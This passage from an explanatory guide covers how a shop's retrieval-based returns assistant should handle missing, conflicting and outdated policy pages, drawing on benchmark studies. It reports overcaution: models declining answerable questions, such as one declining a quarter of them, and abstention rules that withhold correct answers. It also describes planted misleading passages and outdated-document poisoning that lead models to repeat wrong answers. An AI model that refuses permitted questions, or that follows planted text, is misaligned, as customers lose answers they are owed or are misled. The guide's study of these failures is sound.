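Declining too often is also a problem. For *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 answerable questions about fictional companies and products, so that models couldn't rely on memory. They made 54 unanswerable versions by removing the relevant documents, and added six questions with contradictory or cut-off passages. Among 15 models from 2024 and 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained correctly most often, 95% of the time in Japanese and 97% in English, but it also declined 25.9% of the answerable questions on average. GPT-5 abstained correctly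 almost as often, 90% and 93% of the time, but declined only 6.5% of the answerable questions. A shop should therefore measure both rates before it chooses a model.

Cut-off passages cause models both to answer without enough evidence and to decline when the evidence is there. In a test of only three questions, Itai and colleagues found that models usually abstained when a passage was incomplete, but sometimes filled the gap from general knowledge if the question was vague. When they split large tables across several passages, nearly all the models failed to find the data, and many declined to answer even though the passages together contained all of it. In that case the shop needs to fix how it splits documents, since adding a new page wouldn't help.

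### Answering in part

The soundbar question has a covered part, the postage, and an uncovered one. A single verdict of "insufficient" would withhold both answers.

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a small pilot on questions of this kind. He wrote five three-part questions on subjects such as visas and university admission. For each question he prepared six sets of reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each of the 30 cases five times, and another model call judged every part separately.

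Without an instruction to stay within the material, Claude made an unsupported claim for 71% of the parts of questions that the material didn't cover, and Llama did so for 90%. Mohammadi then added a one-sentence instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover a part. The rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama, but Llama also began to withhold answers to 7% of the parts it could have answered.

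The instruction has almost no downside, so the shop should include it. Even with it, models still made the material sound more definite than it was. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". If the audio page stated that the shop "usually" refuses opened items, the assistant might tell a customer that the shop always refuses them.

Judges often miss this fault. Once the instruction was in place, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged an added claim in only 2% of Claude's answers to covered parts, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged one in 17% of the same answers. Mohammadi's labels matched Haiku's on 20 of 30 parts and Sonnet's on 22. The pilot had one author, two models and 30 cases, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

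His scoring also accepted answers that said nothing about a part of the question the documents didn't cover. The shop shouldn't accept them, because a customer who reads only "You pay the postage" will reasonably conclude that the shop accepts the return. The covered part needs a condition: "If we accept the return, you pay the postage. I can't confirm whether we accept opened soundbars."

### A trigger for the missing page

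A sufficiency check might not catch the soundbar case. The general page supports a definite and plausible answer, "yes, within 14 days", and gives no sign of an exception. A strict rater might notice that the page doesn't mention opened items, but the shop shouldn't count on that. The escalation rule needs information from outside the passages, such as the list of expected pages, which records that audio goods have their own rule.

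The trigger could read: *the customer asks about returning an audio product, has opened it or hasn't said, and the passages don't include the current rule on opened audio goods.* The system then follows these steps:

1. If the search gave an error or an empty list, it retries once. If that fails, it escalates the question as a technical fault.
2. If the search worked, it runs one more search for "opened audio goods returns" across all policy pages, without filters.
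3. If that search finds the rule, the assistant drafts a new answer from it. If the customer hasn't said whether she opened the item, the assistant asks.
4. If the rule is still missing, the assistant answers only the postage question, with its condition, and asks the customer not to send the soundbar back yet. It sends the return question to a reviewer with both sets of results and the label "rule on opened audio goods not found".
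5. If no reviewer replies within one working day, the question goes to the returns manager. The shop counts the 14 days up to the date of the customer's question, so that its own delay doesn't cost her the right to return.

If the reviewer finds that nobody ever loaded the page, loading it fixes the answer for later customers as well.

The trigger must not apply to every opened product. If a customer has opened a toaster and the shop has no special rule for kitchen goods, the general page is enough and escalation would waste time. The list should record "no exception" for kitchen goods, because a blank entry could also mean that nobody has checked. The shop can test the trigger by removing the audio page from a copy of the collection and asking about the soundbar again.

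## When the sources disagree

A customer bought a keyboard from the shop 20 days ago and asks whether she can return it. The assistant's search finds two returns pages. One allows returns within 30 days of purchase and the other within 14. Either page alone would be sufficient context for a definite answer, but she can return the keyboard only under the 30-day policy.

The right response depends on why the pages disagree. If the 14-day page replaced the 30-day page, software can choose the newer one. If one page covers online orders and the other covers shop purchases, the assistant only has to ask where she bought the keyboard. But if two departments each wrote a policy without telling the other, someone with authority over both has to decide.

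### Five types

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible relationships between search results into five types and proposes a suitable response to each.

| Type | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Pages say the Titanic set sail in "April 1912" or on "10th April 1912" | Give one clear answer, without alternatives or doubt |
| Complementary information | Whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city | Combine the partial answers without presenting a debate |
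| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Sources disagree about whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Summarise the different views neutrally |
| Outdated information | Pages count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage, depending on their dates | Give the newest figure, and mention older ones if useful |
| Misinformation | One page gives the wrong release date for a season of *Prison Break* | Ignore the wrong source |

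The researchers distinguish complementary information from a real conflict by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources at once. Short extracts can make this hard to judge. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", search snippets gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history.

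The researchers used these types to build CONFLICTS, a benchmark of 458 questions with about nine web search results each. Two annotators labelled each question separately and then settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. They found no conflict in 161 cases, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in 5. The researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so these counts don't show how common conflicts are on the web or in a shop's documents.

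### Which disagreements need a person

Most of the five types don't need a reviewer every time. If the shop's collection includes reviews in which some buyers call the keyboard quiet and others call it loud, the assistant can report both views. If a customer claims in a forum post that the limit is 60 days, a rule to use only official policy pages will exclude the post.

The shop can also let software choose the newer page if the same team owns both pages, they cover the same purchases, and the newer one is already in force. The rule is risky without these conditions. A 2026 page on refurbished keyboards doesn't replace an older page on new ones, and a page loaded in December may describe a policy that starts in January. Even when the rule works, someone should tell the team that the old page is still in the collection.

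A conflict between two departments' current policies doesn't fit the classification well. The annotators could have labelled a conflict "other" but never did, probably because the questions came from general web searches. The closest type is conflicting opinions, for which the expected response is a neutral summary. A reply that customer service allows 14 days and online sales allows 30 would be accurate, but the customer still wouldn't know whether to send the keyboard back. She needs a decision, and both the model and an ordinary reviewer may lack the authority to make it.

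Some disagreements make no difference to the person asking. Under either page, a customer can return a keyboard bought 10 days ago but not one bought 40 days ago. Only customers who ask between day 15 and day 30 need the conflict resolved before they get an answer. The system could check whether a disagreement matters by drafting an answer from each page and comparing them. Cattan and colleagues similarly gave their annotators a model's answer from each search result, but told them to treat these answers only as hints.

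The wording still matters when the answers agree. If the assistant tells the customer on day 10 that she has 30 days, she may wait until day 20, so it should give her the earlier deadline.

### Classifying the conflict before answering

Cattan and colleagues tested whether models respond better when they identify the type of conflict first. In the "pipeline" version, the model named the type in one step and wrote the answer in the next. In another version, the researchers gave it the correct type. These are the shares of suitable responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking mode on:

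| Type | Ordinary prompt | Model classifies first | Model receives the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information and misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Classification doubled the share of suitable responses when opinions conflicted. With the ordinary prompt, the model often gave only one view or strongly favoured one.

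When there was no conflict, the score fell from 78.4% to 74.7%, a difference of about six questions that could be chance. But a version that classified and answered in a single step scored even lower, at 71.0%. Wrong labels probably explain much of the loss, since supplying the correct label raised the score to 90.1%. In a separate test of classification, the most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right type only 65.3% of the time.

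A false alarm of this kind can spoil a good answer. Cattan and colleagues read 40 unsuitable responses and found that the model often expressed doubt or listed several possible answers when the sources agreed or some were merely out of date. For example, a shop's customer might read "You may have 14 or 30 days" when only the 14-day limit applies. If the shop escalates every reported conflict, a false alarm also takes up a reviewer's time.

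Whether classification is worthwhile therefore depends on how common each type is. Suppose every question in a collection involves either conflicting opinions or no conflict. The pipeline gains 37.1 points on the first group and loses 3.7 on the second, so it does more harm than good if fewer than about 9% of questions involve conflicting opinions. On the open web, conflicts of some kind may be common enough to justify classification. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* reports that as many as 25% of unambiguous questions can bring up conflicting sources in a Google search.

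But most of the shop's conflicts are between old and new pages. For outdated information and misinformation combined, classifying the conflict gained only 1.6 points, or about one question in 66. The shop would probably do better to record each page's date, owner and scope than to have a model guess the type of conflict from the text.

In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained four fairly small open models to write out similar steps. Each model marks every document as supporting an answer, partly supporting it or irrelevant, then names one of the five types, and finally answers or refuses. On 736 test questions, the models' F1 for refusals rose from at most 0.429 before training to at least 0.826 after it. F1 combines the share of refusals that were right with the share of necessary refusals that the model made.

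That is a large improvement, but it mainly concerns missing evidence, because questions called for a refusal when their documents couldn't support an answer. In the main comparison, changes in the score for giving the response that suits the conflict type ranged from a fall of 0.03 to a rise of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The two studies also differ on how much the correct label helps. The label raised suitable responses by an average of 24 points in the experiments by Cattan and colleagues, but by only 0.013, or about one point, for the models that Mishra and colleagues had trained. Those models already named a type, so the label added less. The untrained versions did worse on most measures when they received the label, which suggests that small models may be unable to use it.

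Both sets of scores depend on language models judging whether a response suits the conflict. Cattan and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 89 of 100 examples. In Mishra and colleagues' work, agreement between judges and people had a kappa of 0.41, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. People agreed with each other at 0.67, so part of the difficulty is that people also disagree about what is suitable.

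### Comparing passages in pairs

Before anyone can resolve a conflict, the system has to find it. The most direct method is to test every pair of passages for a contradiction. With *n* passages, each can pair with *n* − 1 others, and halving the total avoids counting each pair twice:

Number of pairs = *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Five passages make 10 pairs, 20 make 190, and 40 make 780. Doubling the number of passages roughly quadruples the number of pairs to check.

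*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced language model calls by first using a small classifier to compare the embeddings of each pair. The classifier classified 73% of pairs by itself, and only the low-confidence pairs went to a language model.

| Method | Accuracy on 5,000 pairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Language model checks every pair | 95.1% | $34.00 |
| Small classifier alone | 89.2% | No model fees |
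| Classifier, then language model when unsure | 90.8% | $12.80 |

The combined method is cheaper mostly because it allows more errors. It saves about four cents on a question with five passages. That saving would matter to a web search company, but a small shop could reasonably pay for the more accurate check.

The combined method found 85.6% of the conflicting pairs, and 92.1% of its flags were correct. Together with the overall accuracy, those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the pairs that agreed. A question with five passages has ten pairs, so if the errors were independent, five passages in full agreement would produce at least one false alarm roughly 40% of the time. The real rate is probably lower, because each passage appears in four pairs and the errors will tend to cluster, but it could still be well above 5%.

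The researchers made the test set for these results by having GPT-4o insert contradictions, and 91% of the insertions had worked in a check of 100 samples. The classifier's F1 for finding conflicts was 88.7% on this set and 83.4% on a set of naturally ambiguous questions. Conflicts of opinion were the hardest to identify because the line between fact and opinion is often unclear.

ConflictRAG then applies a different rule to each type of conflict. It gives priority to the newest source when the dates differ and presents all sides when opinions differ. For contradictory facts, it scores each source on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and agreement with the other sources, giving more weight to the criteria on which the sources differ most. Its choice matched human judgement in 82.7% of 200 cases, compared with 78.3% when a language model simply picked a source.

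A ranking like this will nearly always put one source first, even when the shop has no basis for preferring it. If customer service and online sales have equal authority and wrote their pages in the same month, relevance or specificity could determine which return period the customer is given. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between sources can also mislead, because several wrong sources can outweigh a correct one. Removing that criterion lowered accuracy by only 2.1%, so a shop with many copied pages might well leave it out.

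### Grouping the claims

Another method, described in *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026), uses a small model to extract the answer each passage supports and score the strength of the evidence, instead of comparing passages in pairs. The system groups equivalent answers, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and keeps incompatible ones apart. The number of readings grows only in proportion to the number of passages.

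The system then converts the scores into belief and ignorance. If there are *M* possible answers and a passage's scores add up to *E*, then:

Belief in an answer = its score ÷ (*E* + *M*)

Ignorance = *M* ÷ (*E* + *M*)

Suppose the two possible answers are 14 days and 30 days, and each passage gives its own answer a score of 8. Each passage then has a belief of 0.8 in its answer and an ignorance of 0.2. The amount of conflict between the two pages is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A standard way of combining such evidence, Dempster's rule, discards the conflict and rescales what remains, which would leave an uncertainty of only 0.11. EvidentialRAG moves 60% of the conflict into the uncertainty:

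0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42

The system answers directly if the uncertainty is below 0.35, reports the disagreement if it is at least 0.35 but below 0.65, and abstains if it is 0.65 or above. Here the uncertainty falls in the middle range, so the system reports the disagreement between the two pages. The same formulas give a less reassuring result if the search returns two pieces of the 30-day page, as it did in the earphones example.

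| Limits in the passages, in order | Uncertainty | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 14 | 0.04 | Answers "14 days" |
| 30, 14 | 0.42 | Reports the disagreement |
| 30, 30, 14 | 0.47 | Reports the disagreement |
| 30, 14, 30 | 0.22 | Answers "30 days" |

The last two rows contain the same passages. The system combines them one at a time, so a passage that arrives after a conflict can reduce the uncertainty again. It also treats two pieces of one page as independent evidence. A team using this method should first merge passages from the same page.

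On questions with ambiguous or contradictory passages, EvidentialRAG made unsupported claims in 34.8% of its responses, compared with 45.3% for an earlier system called Corrective RAG. It acknowledged the disagreement and avoided an overconfident answer in 51.2% of conflicts, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG, but nearly half of the conflicts still didn't get a suitable response. It also abstained more often, in 39.2% of cases compared with 25.1%. On questions that required several facts but had no built-in conflicts, it abstained 5.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Corrective RAG, so it doesn't seem to abstain more in general.

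Grouping can also introduce errors. The small model extracted the right claim from 91.4% of 100 passages that people had labelled. If errors are independent, it would read all five passages correctly only about 64% of the time. It could hide a conflict by merging "14 days from purchase" with "14 days from delivery", or create a false one by separating "14 days" from "two weeks". Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats all passages as equally reliable, regardless of authority, date or jurisdiction. For high-stakes uses, they recommend more cautious thresholds and handing cases to a person.

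### One model reads everything

A language model can also check all the passages for conflicts in a single call. This can catch contradictions that appear only when three or more passages are read together. For example, one page sets a 14-day limit for computer accessories, another sets a 30-day limit for gaming products, and a third lists the customer's keyboard under both headings. No two of these pages contradict each other, but together they give the keyboard two different limits.

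*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) tested this approach on 1,867 sets of documents, most of which contained contradictions written by a model. The best version of Claude 3 Sonnet was right about 95% of the sets it flagged but found only 57% of the contradictory ones. Models were best at finding contradictions between two documents, of which one version of Llama 3.3 found 89%. No model found more than 46% of the contradictions within a single document.

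Contradictions that depended on a third document were also hard to recognise, and human annotators caught only 17 of 40. Some of them may not have been real, though, since the first two documents in the paper's example have identical text and can't contradict each other.

The 95% figure would not carry over to the shop, because 63% of the sets in the test had contradictions. The results imply that the model wrongly flagged about 5% of consistent sets. If 5% of 1,000 questions at the shop bring up conflicting passages, the model would catch 28 of the 50 conflicts and raise about 46 false alarms, so fewer than four in ten flags would be right. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may do much better.

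*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits the finished answer into claims and labels each claim against each document. It then counts the claims that some documents support and others contradict. An answer with five claims and eight documents needs 40 comparisons, and doubling the documents only doubles the work. This would suit a reviewer who already checks one claim at a time, because another document can contradict a claim that has a good citation. It could miss conflicts about anything the answer leaves out.

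### The two sentences side by side

A warning that "the passages conflict" doesn't help a reviewer much, especially when 20 passages make 190 possible pairs. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) therefore tests whether models can identify the specific answers that conflict. It measures how many of the real conflicts a model finds and how many of the conflicts it reports are real. A shop should expect the same of its software, which could then show the reviewer a table like this:

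| | 30-day page | 14-day page |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "Return items within 30 days of purchase." | "Return items within 14 days of purchase." |
| In force since | March 2024 | January 2026 |
| Owner | Online sales | Customer service |
| Applies to | Online orders | All purchases |
| Replaced by | Nothing listed | Nothing listed |

The customer ordered her keyboard online 20 days ago. The 14-day page is newer, but the 30-day page specifically covers online orders and may be an exception that is still in force. Always following the newer page would mean refusing the return, while always following the more specific page would mean accepting it. The table shows the reviewer why neither rule is safe and which two teams to ask.

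Without each page's owner and scope, the reviewer would know only which page was newer, and would probably choose 14 days. If customer service owned both pages and both applied to all purchases, that would be the right choice, and the shop's rule could have produced the same answer without a reviewer.

The reviewer should be able to open the text around each sentence, since the Toyota dates stopped conflicting once people read the full articles. The screen should hide which page the software prefers until the reviewer has decided, as it should with the software's verdict on a claim.

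A reviewer who works for customer service may not have the authority to overrule online sales, so the question goes to the returns manager. If the manager decides that online orders keep the 30-day limit, the customer can return her keyboard, and someone should add a sentence to the 14-day page saying that the 14-day limit doesn't apply to online orders. Otherwise the same conflict will come up the next time an online customer asks about a return after 20 days.

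## When the search finds something wrong

A customer bought a printer from the shop 18 days ago and asks whether he can return it. The search finds only the general returns page from 2024, and the assistant replies, "Yes, you can return it within 30 days of purchase." The right answer is no, because the shop cut the limit to 14 days in January 2026.

The reply passes all the checks described so far. The page is sufficient context and supports the claim word for word, and the model received no other page that contradicts it. The system has no reason to search again because it already has a full answer. To catch the error, a person or tool has to supply outside information that the page is no longer current.

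### Five kinds of wrong passage

| What is wrong | Example from the shop | What the record can show | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity or jurisdiction | The page covers the Irish branch, but the customer bought in Britain | The branch's name beside the place the customer gave | The reviewer, or the customer if he hasn't said where he bought it |
| Outdated version | The 2024 page | An old date, which is a reason for doubt but no proof | The page's owner |
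| Draft or withdrawn document | A proposal for 60-day returns that the managers rejected | A title or status field, if someone marked the document | The document's owner |
| Passage cut off from its exception | "Return items within 14 days", without the next sentence, "Sale items are final" | The surrounding text | Any reviewer who opens it |
| False statement | A current page with a typing error, "41 days" for "14 days" | Nothing | Someone who applies the rule every day |

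A reviewer can easily see that a passage covers the wrong product, place or version when the question names the right one. In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) give the example of a developer who asks how stable a function is in version 15.14.0 of the Node.js software. An ordinary search returns similar passages from three versions, and only the newest tells developers to stop using the function. A reviewer can check each passage's version number against the one in the question. But customers don't name the version of a returns policy, and similarity scores barely separate an old version from a new one, as *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also notes.

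Systems that search the web may often miss exceptions. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models often answer from the short extracts in the search results without opening the pages, so they would miss an exception further down the page.

Stéphan Donzé, whose company sells document management software, says in BetaNews' *Combating misinformation with AI document management* that expired files and drafts used to be easier to avoid. A salesperson using ordinary search would see a price list labelled "EXPIRED DO NOT USE" and skip it, while a chatbot would give her the price without the label. Putting titles in the review record would let a reviewer see that warning, but only for files that someone has labelled.

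False statements are the hardest to see. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes two wrong answers that accurately repeated their sources, a forum joke and a satirical article. Most readers would recognise a joke, but only someone who knows the shop's policy, such as a member of the returns desk, would question "41 days". A reviewer from an outside agency would probably miss it. People can also plant false text in a collection.

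### The GRAB-RAG experiment

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to abstain when its passages aren't good enough. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this with a benchmark called GRAB-RAG. It has 500 questions from Natural Questions, most of which need a single fact, and 500 from HotpotQA, which need facts from two passages. The models received five passages with each question, under up to four conditions:

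- **Supportive:** all five passages come from the pages that hold the answer.
- **Degraded:** three do, and two are on a related subject but lack the answer.
- **Missing:** all five are related but lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** four lack the answer, and one gives a wrong answer that Setiawan's software has substituted for the right one. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn names Anne Archer instead.

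A model should answer under the first two conditions and abstain under the others. The software could make a clean substitution for only 532 of the questions.

Setiawan tested five abstention policies on each of three models: Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), Qwen2.5, with 7 billion, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. The table shows averages across the models and question sets. The last column covers questions that a model answered correctly from supportive passages when told to abstain if the passages lacked the answer. That policy therefore scores zero by definition.

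| Policy | Answered despite a misleading passage | Answered with supportive passages | Correct answers lost with supportive passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Also abstain if they lack the answer | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Reason about whether they are sufficient, then decide | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Abstain if the answer differs from the model's own answer without passages | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
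| Abstain if any passage contradicts the model's own answer | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

With the explicit instruction to abstain, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing. When a fluent passage supported a wrong answer, they answered 13.6% to 74.3% of questions, depending on the model and question set. They repeated the planted answer in 63% of these cases and gave the right one in only 3%. The models were told to check whether the passages contain enough information to answer, which a misleading passage does.

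The models were more easily misled on Natural Questions, where they answered 43.1% to 74.3% of the time under that instruction. Setiawan suggests that in HotpotQA a substitution may disturb the links between facts, which would make it easier to detect. A question about a time limit needs one fact from one page, so Natural Questions is probably the better guide for the shop.

In a check of 200 substitutions, 13% made little sense, including one that replaced the Dutch Empire with a brewery. Leaving these out of the checked sample didn't remove the effect. A lapsed policy page was once correct, so it has no such flaws and may be harder to detect than the planted errors.

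### Do larger models do better?

The evidence on how large models behave is mixed, and GRAB-RAG doesn't settle the question. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 facts that had changed in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They asked a model about each fact without documents and, if it answered correctly, asked again with one outdated document. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine (89%), 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

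The medical result shows that a model able to answer correctly can still switch to a wrong answer. But the paper doesn't make clear which instruction GPT-5.5 received, and the instruction can greatly change the failure rate. On medical questions, telling small models to follow the document in any conflict raised the failure rate from 37% to 75% for a Qwen model and from 30% to 66% for a Llama model.

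Other studies also report very different rates. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight models followed a contradicting document 95% to 99% of the time when told to answer only from it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found similar rates for nearly all models shown such a document by itself, though Llama followed it only 72% of the time on well-known facts. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, by contrast, a model that simply read a wrong passage answered incorrectly only 20% of the time on questions it could answer unaided.

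When Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) altered passages in several ways in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% of questions correctly and three Claude models answered 76.0% to 79.4%. Gemini had written the alterations itself, which may have put it at a disadvantage. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) also found that GPT and Claude kept their own answers more often than Gemini did. The most common failure was following the wrong document without registering any conflict. Models flagged conflicts least often in psychology, the subject in which the false documents misled them most.

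These studies mostly concern facts that a model could have learned in training, but it could not have learned a small shop's new returns limit that way. The shop should keep the instruction to answer only from the passages, but that instruction also requires the model to follow the 2024 page, so the warning has to come from elsewhere.

### Expiry dates and status fields

The simplest warning is a field that gives a page's status, such as "in force", "draft" or "withdrawn", or its expiry date. Software can then exclude lapsed pages before the search, without needing a model to judge them. But like the list of expected pages, the field works only if someone fills it in, so a blank should count as a warning. At first this will cause many false alarms, because most valid pages will also have blanks. The shop should therefore start with the few pages that set time limits and prices.

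A publication date is much less useful than a statement of when a policy stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, with the question dated before and then after a change in the official advice. Two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters switched to the new answer in only 7 and 6 of 50 cases. When the document included an explicit end date, they switched in 47 to 50 cases. The shop could add a line such as "Applies to purchases until 31 December 2025" to the 2024 page. However, the models in the experiment were given two answers to choose from, including the new one. With only the 2024 page, the assistant could learn that the 30-day limit has ended but not what replaced it, so it would have to search again or escalate.

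The line refers to purchases because someone who bought a printer on 30 December 2025 and asked on 18 January might still be entitled to 30 days. A filter that hid the old page from 1 January would lead to a wrong refusal.

Wrong dates can do more harm than missing ones. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking method that favoured newer documents. With correct dates, it cut the failure rate by 4.6 to 10 points, but with incorrect dates it never put the current document first. Each search in that test had a current document to choose, but the printer search has none.

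A model can try to judge a document's status itself. Given the dates, the small Qwen model labelled 77 of 87 outdated medical recommendations "superseded" or "uncertain" and wrongly flagged one of 87 current ones. The small Llama model flagged all 87 outdated ones, but also 39 current ones. When the same models then answered questions from documents they had flagged, they still failed in most cases (36 of 49 for Qwen). A flag should therefore trigger escalation, since the model may still fail after raising it. Models may judge a shop's pages less well, because medical advice is widely published.

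### A mismatch between question and passage

Software can extract the product, place and purchase date from a question and compare them with fields that describe what each page covers. Huwiler and colleagues built a system that does this for software versions and searches only the version the user names. It correctly answered all 20 questions about a specific version, while ordinary search answered 55% of them. Across all 100 test questions, its accuracy was 90%, compared with 58% for ordinary search. With a smaller model, the gap narrowed to 55% against 47%. Even with the larger model, the system interpreted 92% of questions correctly.

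This trigger would catch the page for the Irish branch. It raises false alarms when the two sides use different words for the same thing, such as "Belfast" and "United Kingdom", or "earphones" and "audio goods". A list of equivalent terms will prevent most of these. If the customer hasn't said where he bought the item, the assistant can ask. None of this helps with the printer, because the 2024 page covers every product and every customer.

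### The model's own answer

The last two GRAB-RAG policies compare the passages with the model's own answer. The model first answers from the passages, then answers again without them. If it can't answer the second time, or is less than 50% confident, both policies keep the first answer. Otherwise, one policy compares the two answers, and the other uses a separate classifier to test whether any passage contradicts the second answer.

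Both reduce wrong answers, but they also withhold many answers based on supportive passages. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions bring up a misleading passage and the rest bring up supportive ones. On the GRAB-RAG averages, comparing the two answers would stop about 14 more answers based on misleading passages than the plain instruction to abstain. It would also withhold about 436 more answers based on supportive passages, some of them wrong for other reasons. The classifier also fails when the model's memory and the misleading passage agree on the same wrong answer.

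A reviewer also can't tell from a disagreement which side is wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* found that the gap between a model's answers with and without a passage widens when the passage is wrong, but is just as wide when the model is the one that's wrong. Large models can reject sound sources. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise documents whose claims they would normally accept. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned first, only 42.4% of its summaries were faithful, because it treated correct but surprising claims as suspect.

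Large models do better when they examine the conflict instead of abstaining. Chen and colleagues had models state both answers, identify the claim that caused the conflict and then decide. Gemini's accuracy on altered passages rose from 63.0% to 78.1%, and Claude's rose by 2.2 to 4.6 points. Much of Gemini's gain was possible without these steps, since a simple instruction to override passages that conflict with established facts raised its accuracy to 73.5%.

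For the shop's own policies, this trigger could do more harm than good. If the model's default answer is 30 days because many shops allow that, it will match the lapsed page and conflict with the current one. The trigger makes more sense for general facts, such as whether a printer works on British mains voltage.

In a test with Llama on Natural Questions, Setiawan also gave the classifier the correct answer instead of the model's own. The share of correct answers lost with supportive passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while protection against misleading passages stayed about the same. The method therefore depends heavily on a reliable reference. The shop could have the returns manager keep a short table of current time limits, and could escalate any reply that gives a different number.

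### A second collection

A search of another collection can supply a reference that doesn't depend on the model's memory. For the printer, the system could look up the time limit in the manual that staff use at the returns desk. Setiawan suggested a second independent search as a possible signal but did not test it.

Suppose the help pages and the manual are each wrong on 5% of questions, independently. They will then conflict on about 9.5% of questions, and the help page will be right in half of those conflicts. Both will be wrong on only 0.25%. But the two are unlikely to be independent. If someone copied the help page into the manual in 2024, both will give 30 days, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring. A good second source is one a different team maintains or one the shop can't trade without, such as the date check in its refund software.

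### Complaints

Complaints can reveal errors that nobody thought to check for, including false statements on current pages. But they arrive after the harm, and some errors are less likely to lead to one. A customer wrongly told that the printer can be returned will find out when the returns desk refuses it, while one wrongly told that it can't may keep it and never learn of the mistake. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the answers are correct.

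Many customer complaints will be false alarms from people who dislike a correct refusal. Reports from returns staff are more reliable because staff see both the assistant's promise and the rule they have to apply. One staff report could be enough to suspend a page until its owner checks it, while a customer's complaint could start a review without suspending the page.

### A trigger for the lapsed page

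For the printer, the trigger could read: *the passage that sets the time limit has no owner, no status or no stated period of validity, or that period excludes the customer's purchase date.* The 2024 page has no listed owner, so the system would act as follows:

1. It holds the reply and tells the customer that the shop is checking the time limit.
2. It searches the staff manual and finds "14 days".
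3. It sends a reviewer both sentences, with the missing fields marked.
4. The reviewer asks customer service which limit applies, and then tells the customer that he can't return the printer.
5. If no reviewer replies within one working day, the question goes to the returns manager. The system never releases the 30-day answer by default.

Even if the manual also gave 30 days, the blank fields would still send the page to a reviewer. But the trigger would miss the page if someone had wrongly marked it "in force".

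### Correcting the page and recalling earlier answers

If staff correct only the reply, the 2024 page can still mislead the next customer. The page's owner, or the returns manager if the page has no owner, should remove it from the searchable collection and keep an archived copy elsewhere. Staff also need to remove every passage made from the page, any copies in other folders, and any stored replies that the assistant reuses. They should then ask the printer question again and check the record, because a forgotten copy would produce the same answer.

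The shop also has to find the customers who have already received wrong answers. The studies above stop at the answer, so advice on this rests on reasoning. Staff should search the log for every answer since 1 January for which any part of the page reached the model, whether or not the answer cited it. Suppose they find 600:

| When the customer asked | Answers | Effect of the error | What the shop should do |
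|---|---|---|---|
| Within 14 days of purchase | 420 | The customer could return the item but was given a deadline that is too late | Write at once to those whose 14 days haven't ended, and review the rest |
| Between day 15 and day 30 | 120 | The assistant wrongly said yes | Decide whether to honour the promise, then write |
| After day 30 | 60 | The answer was no under either policy | Nothing |

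The 420 are easy to overlook because their "yes" was right, but messaging them promptly could keep some of them from missing the real deadline.

The returns manager decides whether to honour the 30 days. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* made the airline pay for its chatbot's wrong reply, which is one reason to be generous to customers who relied on the assistant. The shop should also tell the returns desk about the wrong answer, because it won't be able to reach everyone who received it. Some customers won't have given an order number, and their details may be masked in the long-term log. If they arrive with a screenshot of the 30-day promise, staff need to know that it is genuine.

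## Deciding which answers go to a person

A service can start by having a person check every answer. Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales that gives free advice on matters such as benefits and debt, did this with an assistant called Caddy. The network's group for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built the first version, and the British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) helped develop it further.

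### Caddy at Citizens Advice

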